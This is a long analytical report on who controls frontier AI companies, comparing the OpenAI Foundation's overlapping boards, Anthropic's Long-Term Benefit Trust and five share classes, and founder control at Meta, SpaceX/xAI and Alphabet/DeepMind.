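Even so, the balance of the board has shifted toward finance, the field of all three directors who have joined both boards since the start of 2025. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who have made their careers in AI research, have no vote at OpenAI Group. The agreements with the attorneys general partly explain this, because they bar the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from OpenAI Group's board. But they don't prevent the Foundation from appointing another safety researcher to that board.

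### What the overlap does to the Foundation's role as a check

Suppose OpenAI Group's directors approve a campaign against a new safety law because they think it fairly balances the interests of shareholders and the public. The Foundation's directors, who owe their duty to the mission, might then have to consider whether the people who approved the campaign should keep their seats. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be judging their own decision.

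The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can change the result when the others are closely divided. If OpenAI Group's board approves something by five votes to four, the four opponents and the two Foundation-only directors hold six of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board. They could then replace some of OpenAI Group's directors. This assumes that everyone attends, nobody changes sides and an ordinary majority decides. Before Christiano joined, the same four and Kolter would have had only five of ten votes. If OpenAI Group's board votes six to three, the opponents still lose at the Foundation by six to five. Reversing that result would take four Foundation-only directors, and outvoting all nine shared directors would take ten.

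Several critics made this point when the restructuring was announced. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, said that the near-identical boards significantly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, calling the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

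Weissman's claim now looks too strong. Kolter has since testified that the Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked for delays to models. The old nonprofit board had also dismissed Altman in 2023, though the decision did not last. But the committee's requests are little evidence of whether the full Foundation board would overrule OpenAI Group on a commercial question, and there is no public example of it doing so since the restructuring.

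OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Sutskever worked at the company, and a completely separate Foundation board might be as isolated from it as the other three were. Two boards with different members could also spend months in dispute, delaying decisions the company needed.

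However, the Foundation does not need so much overlap to stay informed. Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive. OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same rights. OpenAI's defence also assumes that the mission and commercial success usually align, but the Foundation's power over the board matters most when they conflict.

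The Foundation's control gives OpenAI Group's directors considerable protection from outside investors. Microsoft holds slightly more ordinary stock than the Foundation did at the restructuring, but it cannot appoint any directors. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, the power to appoint and remove directors would mostly strengthen their position against large shareholders. It cited a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid. These rights can protect the mission from investors, but they also help the current directors keep their seats.

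Weissman thought the Foundation would do too little, but Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, warned investors that a charity legally bound to put its mission before the share price could act against them at any time. Both were describing the same legal powers. Whether the Foundation uses them depends on who its directors are and what they think their job is.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that he undervalued the Foundation's oversight role. Because the question was about research staff, he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole purpose. But the Foundation's hiring is consistent with its being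 a grantmaking organization. By September 2026 it had recruited people to run its grant programmes but still had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for supervising OpenAI Group. Its directors work part-time, so they would have to rely heavily on information from the company they oversee.

### Has OpenAI met the requirement for separate directors?

Both attorneys general required more separation between the boards by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The Delaware terms required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, not to serve at OpenAI Group. Kolter already counted as one of the two. Vélez and Vince did not count because they also joined OpenAI Group's board.

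Christiano's appointment on 9 September filled the second place, about seven weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation linked it to the commitments made to the attorneys general and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests.

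OpenAI has clearly met the Delaware requirement as the state's Department of Justice described it. It is a little less clear whether OpenAI has met California's, which called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025. OpenAI had also said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving there exclusively, which suggests that it expected someone to leave OpenAI Group's board. On a strict reading, OpenAI might still not have met the term. But "current" could also mean a director in office at the deadline, and neither attorney general appears to have objected publicly.

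A newcomer was probably a better choice than an existing director, who would have had a record of decisions at OpenAI Group to defend. Not For Private Gain had also asked in 2025 for a new director with expertise in the safety decisions that the Foundation still controls, and Christiano has that expertise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, and said the appointment was probably a response to bad publicity over the Hugging Face incident. The timing allows that interpretation, but the deadline was also close, so OpenAI would have needed to appoint someone soon anyway. A stronger criticism is that the requirement itself was too weak, since the attorneys general asked for only two separate directors and didn't limit how many others could serve on both boards.

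## How does Anthropic's trust choose the board, and who can overrule it?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who own no part of the company and do not sit on its board. This avoids the overlap that weakens the OpenAI Foundation, where nine of the 11 directors would have to judge their own decisions. But one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty for months in 2026, and Anthropic's founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust since the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

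### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. When it closed its Series C fundraising round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives to balance investors' interests against the public benefit, especially when its decisions would matter far beyond Anthropic. Directors of any public benefit corporation may put the public first, but they usually depend on shareholders to keep their seats. At Anthropic, trustees who have no money in the company hold that power over most of the directors.

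The trust gained its power in steps. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The board later grew to seven seats and the trust's share to four seats. Tying the seats to fundraising gave the trust more influence as Anthropic raised the money to train larger models, and kept it from outvoting the founders and investors in the first years of the arrangement.

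Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a user of the web forum LessWrong, studied the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and gave two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The right to notice doesn't include a veto, so to stop a transfer the trustees would probably have to act through the directors they elect. Theo Francis wrote in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, that the trust can block important decisions, but this seems to be true only indirectly. The September charter did give the trustees a veto over the conversion of their own Class T stock into ordinary shares.

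### Who the trustees are

The trustees elect new trustees, and each serves a one-year term. The trust's internal agreement could contain further rules about who is eligible, as loops pointed out. Short terms make it easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who neglects the job, but also one who is a nuisance. The trust's intended beneficiaries, in principle everyone, have no say in who serves.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, it said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. The trust itself has no financial stake either, because its Class T stock carries no claim on the company's value. If directors chosen by the trust held back a model and Anthropic lost a tenth of its value, the trust would lose nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose roughly $20 billion if the same happened at OpenAI.

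Four people held seats on the trust in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, is chief executive of a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared in the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. He joined in July 2026.
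- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He joined in October 2026.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust's fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Until the trustees fill it, their votes can tie two to two.

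Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs, who comes closest, uses AI tools daily in his research, has written about whether AI-assisted research can be reproduced, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

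This choice is defensible because the trustees' job is to choose directors and judge whether the company is keeping to its purpose under commercial pressure, not to run safety tests. Someone who led a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis should do that job well. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, welcomed Bernanke mainly for his knowledge of how economies react to disruption, and economic disruption is part of AI's effect on the public. But the trustees have to recognize which board candidates could find a gap in a safety report, and this is difficult if none of the trustees could find it. The directors they have elected are not AI safety specialists either, so both the trust and its directors must rely heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers on technical questions.

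### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, whereas most companies with unequal votes have two. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus dated two days before trading began, describes the five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9% on general matters |
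| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

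Public investors can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, including the extra shares its underwriters had an option to buy. The sale totalled about $93.5 billion and covered six or seven per cent of the company. When it set the price, Anthropic (2026) said that existing stockholders were selling about 24 million of the shares and that it would receive no money from those.

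Class F is a single share whose votes rise and fall with everyone else's, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new stock. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes between them, Class F carries about 10.04 billion, enough for the founders to win even if every other shareholder opposes them. If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares to 20 billion, Class F carries about 20.08 billion. The founder with ten votes per share in the invented company described earlier loses control after selling enough shares, but Anthropic's founders cannot lose control this way.

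Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they own about a tenth of the company. After the gifts they would own about 2% but still have more than half of the votes on general matters. They may also have influence over some of the donated shares. Two charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, an irrevocable right to vote their stock, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

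Anthropic justifies this arrangement in its prospectus by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL). Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, acknowledged that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quicker returns, but objected that it concentrates authority over AI safety and acceptable uses in a small group. Both points are fair, because Class F shields the founders from shareholders whether or not the founders are right.

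Investors have become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This helps explain why buyers accepted Anthropic's terms, but shareholder returns don't show that founders will protect anyone besides shareholders.

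### Counting the votes on the board

The next table shows the board as of October 2026, which holders elected each seat before the listing, and which holders decide it now.

| Director | Background | Elected before the listing by | Seat now decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders | Founders |
| Daniela Amodei, chair of the board | President and co-founder | Common shareholders | Founders |
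| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor | Preferred shareholders | Founders |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Trust | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust | Trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May 2026 | Trust | Trust |

The trust elects four directors, and the founders' 50.1% of the vote is enough to decide the other three. Public shareholders cannot decide any of the seats, and Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Before the listing, large investors had a seat of their own, which Razavi held. They no longer have a separate right to that seat, and the founders can now choose who fills it.

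The founders lose control of the Class F votes if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to cast them. The votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders favour a candidate by 60% to 40%, Class F also divides 60 to 40, and the candidate wins. Public shareholders would in effect decide the seat, together with the founders voting their own Class A shares. With all seven founders still involved, this happens only if no four of them agree.

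The trust's majority is less secure than the number of seats suggests. Anthropic told investors that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, meaning a majority of the seats. Kreps left after about two years as a director, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. By 7 October 2026, about five months later, the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the two Amodeis.

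The trust had the right to a majority of the board, but it had elected only three of the six directors, and management and the investors' director could outvote them. This was because the September charter let the chief executive break ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Under the usual rules, a vote of three to three defeats a proposal, so the trust's three directors could have blocked a decision by voting together, although they could not have forced one through. Under the charter, if all six directors met to decide whether to release a model, and the trust's three wanted to wait, Dario Amodei could vote for release and then break the tie in favour of it.

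Amodei presumably could not have broken a tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict of interest. But a three-to-three tie would still have left him in his job. To remove him against the wishes of the other directors, the trust would have needed its fourth director, or for him to take no part in the vote.

Anthropic had to change its charter again before the listing to create Classes E and F, and it may have changed the tie-break then too. The tie-break would matter much less with all seven seats filled, because ties would arise only when a director was absent or abstained. The trust could have removed most of the problem by electing a fourth director. A delay of a month or two is normal after a sudden resignation, and good candidates without conflicts are probably hard to find. But five months is a long time for a body whose main job is to elect directors, particularly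 before a share sale.

The four directors do not have to agree with one another or with the trustees. They owe their duties to Anthropic, and the trust cannot tell them how to vote. It can generally remove them, so trustees who are unhappy with a decision, such as one to release a model, can replace the directors who made it, but by then the company may already have carried it out.

### The nominating committee

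Stock exchanges normally expect only independent directors to sit on the committee that proposes candidates for a listed company's board. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. KSL reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic created the trust partly as a check on management, but the trust's power has allowed a manager to join this committee.

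The exemption probably has only a modest practical effect. The trust chooses its four directors without needing the committee's approval, and the founders can elect the other three no matter who proposes the candidates. Still, the committee may influence which candidates the trustees consider, particularly if the trustees lack staff to run their own search. Anthropic did not have to use the exemption, and the founders would have given up little by accepting an independent committee.

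### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders cannot remove the trust's directors with Class F alone. But Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing. It gives them no money and no vote on ordinary matters, and according to Rijo, they lose it if they go to work for a rival.

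In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal say over the board, but they reversed its decision by threatening to leave for Microsoft. A similar dispute at Anthropic could end in a vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders objected, they could ask employees to vote with them against the trust, and nobody would have to threaten to destroy the company. Employees who thought the directors were right could vote to support them.

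The override also protects Anthropic from a bad trust. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless, or fall under the influence of a government or a rival, and nobody outside could vote them out. It is sensible to consult employees about this, because they know the company and many of them know more about AI safety than the trustees do. But most of them probably have money in Anthropic, as OpenAI's staff had in OpenAI, and they work for the founders. If the trustees want to slow the company down in a way that would substantially lower its value, the people who can overrule them are those with the most to lose. The trust's remaining protection therefore depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need. Popular founders could fairly easily win a bare majority, while a requirement of, say, 85% would let a committed minority protect the trust.

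Critics had complained for some time that outsiders could not examine terms of this kind. On 22 October 2026, Francis called the trust opaque and said its rules were undisclosed. Two weeks earlier, loops had made the same complaint, and had to guess that the trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. loops also noted that the trust was party to a voting agreement that might bind its choice of directors, and asked Anthropic to publish both documents. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment had not mentioned that the trust elected him, so loops worked this out by elimination.

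Anthropic answered much of this criticism on 26 October. Rijo reported that the company filed the trust and founder agreements, along with a stockholders' agreement, as exhibits to its prospectus. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts in the same package. The disclosure was an improvement, but it came more than three years after Anthropic created the trust, at a time when securities law gave the company strong reasons to disclose how it was governed.

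### What happens when most founders have left

Class F disappears once the number of founders remaining in their jointly owned company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep all of Class F's votes. If a decision needs only a majority of the remaining members, two founders could direct 50.1% of the votes when three are left. Class T has no expiry date.

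After Class F lapses, Class A holders would presumably decide the three seats that the founders now control. KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size (two, two and three on a board of seven). Directors would serve three-year terms, and one group would stand for election each year. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders would also need cause to remove a director before the term ends. Even a buyer who acquired every Class A share would win only a minority of the seats.

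Mowshowitz concluded that the trust will run Anthropic from that point. At the least, it will be much stronger than it is today, because it would still elect a majority of the board and the founders would no longer be guaranteed a majority of the general vote. The trust may therefore matter most after most of its designers have left. But if AI develops as quickly as Anthropic expects, many of the most important decisions about it will come while the founders are still there.

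Anthropic has also made provisions in case the trust loses its Class T stock. KSL quoted their aim as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained the stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit requirements. But the law on public benefit corporations gives directors so much discretion that these requirements would be a weak substitute for trustees who believed in them.

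### Pressure from partners who cannot vote

Anthropic's largest business partners hold mostly non-voting stock, but their contracts give them influence. Rijo reported that Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%, and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. The chipmaker Broadcom has committed $42 billion in loans that pay the rent on its equipment. Anthropic owes 9% interest on these, or 13% on any it issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

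None of these companies can remove a director. But Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, against the $131 billion it had on hand before the listing. The share sale covers only part of the difference, and Anthropic will need rapidly growing revenue to cover the rest. If the trust's directors wanted to withhold a profitable model for a year, they would have to explain how the company would pay for the computing power it has already ordered. Microsoft had the same kind of influence over OpenAI in 2023.

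### The trust's record on safety

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Anthropic had created the trust for this kind of decision, since a pause would cost shareholders money for the sake of people outside the company. The trust has no vote of its own on company policy. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, and can replace the directors they elected if those directors support a change the trustees oppose.

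Anthropic has kept to the new position. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as ruling out most of "Pacing the Frontier", a plan for slowing AI development, unless the rest of the industry takes part. The exception is that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own. Perhaps the trustees agreed with the change, or disliked it but did not think it worth a fight over board seats, or lacked the influence to prevent it. Agreement would be defensible, because a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead, and a trustee concerned only with humanity's interests could prefer that Anthropic stay ahead. On any of these explanations, the trust did not keep the commitments in place once Anthropic wanted to drop them.

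The trust has also not kept Anthropic from pursuing AI that improves itself. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. The trust had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board when the company presented this plan to the public.

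Anthropic says the trust helps it balance commercial success with the public good and provides a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The company's first aim in creating the trust was to make directors less dependent on investors, and it has largely achieved that. It is harder to judge whether the trust also restrains the founders, because private advice can change a decision without the public knowing. The trustees can disagree publicly in the commentary that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year. A critical commentary would not bind anyone, but employees would learn from it that the trustees disagreed with the founders before having to vote on whether to overrule the trust.

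## What can a board do when a founder or a parent company holds the votes?

Anthropic's founders have to share control of the board with a trust. Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet have no equivalent body. Their directors have legal duties much like those of directors elsewhere, but the founders have enough votes to replace them all.

| Company | Founders in control | Votes | Share of the company | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
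|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Over 61% | 14% | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82% | About 46% | Holders of most Class B shares, which means Musk |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52% together | Under 11% | The board, but Page and Brin can replace the directors |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from shareholder proposals for one vote per share, in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, both from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). Musk's share of the votes comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus. Its share counts imply that he owns about 46% of the company, including 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can already vote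 but will keep only if he meets performance targets and other conditions.

### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs the board responsible for supervising him. He also sets the direction of Meta's AI work. According to Barchart, he told shareholders at the annual meeting in May 2026 that he saw the main opportunities in AI as better apps and advertising, personal agents, business agents and hardware.

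Meta appointed five directors in 2025:

- Dana White runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts company.
- John Elkann runs Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company.
- Charlie Songhurst is a technology investor and former Microsoft executive.
- Patrick Collison runs the payments company Stripe.
- Dina Powell McCormick, a banker and former White House official, has since joined Meta's management, as Meta (2026) told shareholders.

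All five have experience in business or finance, but none has made a career in AI safety. Tracey Travis and Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, left the board at the May meeting.

Shareholders also voted on several proposals that Zuckerberg opposed. *Meta AGM Results* lists 10.2% support for a proposal on oversight of how Meta uses data for AI, and 26.5% for one on the company's two classes of shares. Zuckerberg cast about two-thirds of the votes, so more than three-quarters of the remaining votes must have supported the proposal on share classes, while only about three in ten supported the one on AI data. If every share had one vote, shareholders would probably have asked Meta to end Zuckerberg's control, but they would still have rejected the AI proposal.

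Outsiders have to estimate these figures because Meta does not report votes by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to support a proposal that Meta do so, but it also failed, with 20.1% support. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee on pay, nominations and governance, had only 56.3% support for re-election. At a company without a controlling shareholder, that result would put a director under pressure to respond to investors' complaints, but Alford could keep her seat as long as Zuckerberg supported her.

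### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, when Musk controlled both companies, and listed its shares four months later. Public investors hold Class A shares, which have one vote each. Musk owns nearly 92% of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which is five directors on a board of either eight or nine. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, and Musk can also decide those because he holds 82% of the combined vote.

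Musk can also remove any other director without giving a reason. SpaceX's charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, so he could replace directors on the same day they voted against him.

Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his positions as chair and chief executive, so the directors cannot dismiss him. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle, that this clause "is not common". Under a more usual charter, the directors could dismiss Musk, and he would have to replace them to reverse the decision.

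Musk could keep this protection with much less stock. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, and any Class B shares Musk sells normally become Class A shares with one vote. If the other holders kept theirs, he could sell all his Class A shares and about nine-tenths of his Class B shares and still hold a majority of Class B. He would then own less than 4% of SpaceX and could lose control of the seats that all shareholders elect. He would still choose most of the board, and he could not be dismissed against his will.

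The board had nine members after Roelof Botha joined in June 2026, and eight after Donald Harrison left in November. The table lists the directors other than Musk and shows whether the board considers each one independent under Nasdaq's rules.

| Director | Connection to Musk or SpaceX | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Shotwell | President of SpaceX | No |
| Antonio Gracias | Former Tesla director; his investment firm leases equipment to xAI | No |
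| Ira Ehrenpreis | Current Tesla director | Yes |
| Randy Glein | His venture capital firm invested in SpaceX | Yes |
| Steve Jurvetson | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 | Yes |
| Luke Nosek | Co-founder of PayPal, as is Musk | Yes |
| Roelof Botha | Musk recruited Botha to PayPal in 2000 | Yes |
| Donald Harrison (resigned) | Executive at Google, which invested in SpaceX | Yes |

Gibson (2026), in *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, called Botha a long-time ally of Musk. Botha used to lead the venture capital firm Sequoia and still advises it. Sequoia invested in SpaceX and two of Musk's other companies, and took part in his purchase of Twitter, according to ifeng's *SpaceX扩大董事会* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story. Most SpaceX directors are legally independent, but nearly all of them have known Musk for years or made money from his companies. These ties probably help them understand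 the business, and some have large investments to protect. But the ties also make directors less likely to oppose him publicly.

Gracias has the most at stake. His firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements that will bring it about $20.2 billion in total. Valor's funds also own about 503 million SpaceX shares, worth $68 billion at the offering price. Although Gracias is not independent, he sits on the committee that recommends directors and sets executives' pay. SpaceX can allow this because it is a controlled company.

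SpaceX's prospectus describes that committee and an audit committee, but no AI safety committee. The board said it oversees the company's most significant risks, while managers are directly responsible for assessing and reducing them. The board may create other committees, but Musk could replace the members of any committee that opposed him.

### Google DeepMind and Alphabet

Google DeepMind does not have its own shareholders or an independent board. Its head reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and the founders, Page and Brin, together have enough votes to choose its members, though neither has a majority alone. Because neither is chief executive, they can replace the person running the company without giving up their own jobs, which Musk and Zuckerberg cannot do.

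Alphabet's board also looks more conventional. The company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) counts seven of the board's ten directors as independent, including the chair, John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University. Only independent directors sit on the committees for audit, risk, pay and nominations. The board met eight times in 2025.

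In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which Hennessy linked partly to generative AI in his letter to shareholders. But its three members also make up the Audit Committee, and Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, chairs both. A separate committee may give them more time for legal and operational risks, but it adds no one with new expertise. Boardroom Alpha's list of the 2026 ballot includes a shareholder proposal for a report or other change on the board's oversight of AI. The proposal failed, and it could not have passed if both founders opposed it.

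When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had considered a legal form used by nonprofits, because they did not think a single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year.

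DeepMind's founders had little leverage because they had already sold the company. They could ask Google for independence, but they had no shares to vote and relied on Google for money and computing power. They could have threatened to leave with their researchers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would have needed another company willing to pay for the work. They should have written any binding oversight they wanted into the terms of the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. Google had good reasons to refuse later, because it was paying for the research and would have had to give up authority over technology it expected to use in its main products. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which made a separation even less likely.

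In August 2026, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the laboratory as a senior vice president. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* reported that he oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. He remains Google's chief AI architect. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had been its chief executive, gave up daily management to become its chair and chief scientist.

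*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the change followed delays to models and several prominent departures. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) described competing explanations of why Hassabis stepped back. An executive at Google's headquarters now holds the job that includes day-to-day control of the models. Hassabis may keep a lot of influence through his reputation and scientific role. But the title of chair does not give him the powers that Hennessy has, because Google DeepMind is a division and Hassabis was not among the ten directors Alphabet's shareholders elected in June.

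### What directors can do without control

Directors at these companies can still advise the founder in private, and a founder with a large stake has a financial reason to listen if they warn about a lawsuit or an accident. Directors can also ask for information that employees would find hard to demand. Outsiders rarely learn whether this changes anything, because a board that persuaded its founder to delay a model would look to them much like one that had never raised the subject.

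A director who fails to persuade the founder can have an objection recorded in the minutes. Regulators and courts can use the record as evidence, and it may make other directors more careful about approving the decision. The record is less useful if shareholders cannot easily sue. At SpaceX, shareholders need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price.

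Resigning can have more effect because it is public. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must disclose this and publish any letter the director wrote about it. Investors, employees and regulators then learn about a dispute the company might have preferred to keep private. But the director can only do this once, and the founder then helps choose the replacement.

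Donald Harrison's resignation from SpaceX's board shows how little outsiders learn when a director leaves quietly. He had been a director since 2015 and stayed for nine months after SpaceX bought xAI, one of Google's competitors. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* (2026) reported his departure. Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* added that he reportedly had no disagreement with the company, and that SpaceX and Tesla were considering a merger. He may have left because of the rivalry with Google, the possible merger, or personal reasons.

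Audit committees have more formal authority. They oversee the accounts and the outside auditors, and stock exchanges require them to have independent members even at controlled companies. SpaceX's committee must also approve or reject many transactions worth more than $120,000 between the company and its insiders. This matters at xAI, which bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. If directors refused to approve such a deal, Musk could have to change the terms or replace the directors, and replacing an audit committee would alarm investors. However, an audit committee mainly checks financial records and conflicts of interest, so it could approve every transaction at a company whose models were dangerous.

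The proposed merger with Tesla tests how far SpaceX's directors will go in negotiations that involve Musk, who controls the company. TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判* reported in November 2026 that Botha and Glein would guide SpaceX's special committee, and three Tesla directors would guide Tesla's. Such committees usually hire their own advisers and can reject an offer. Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025. If SpaceX paid $10 billion too much for Tesla, he would lose about $4.6 billion through his SpaceX shares and gain about $2 billion through his Tesla shares. He would therefore benefit from a low price for Tesla, which makes the Tesla committee's job harder. SpaceX's directors would show more independence by opposing the merger altogether than by negotiating over the price.

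### Should a founder have this much control?

The best argument for founder control is that it protects a company from investors who want quick profits. If a developer found a serious fault in a new model and needed six months to fix it, angry shareholders at an ordinary company could replace the directors who approved the delay. Zuckerberg or Musk could approve the same delay without risking his job. Founder control also makes a struggle like OpenAI's in 2023 much less likely.

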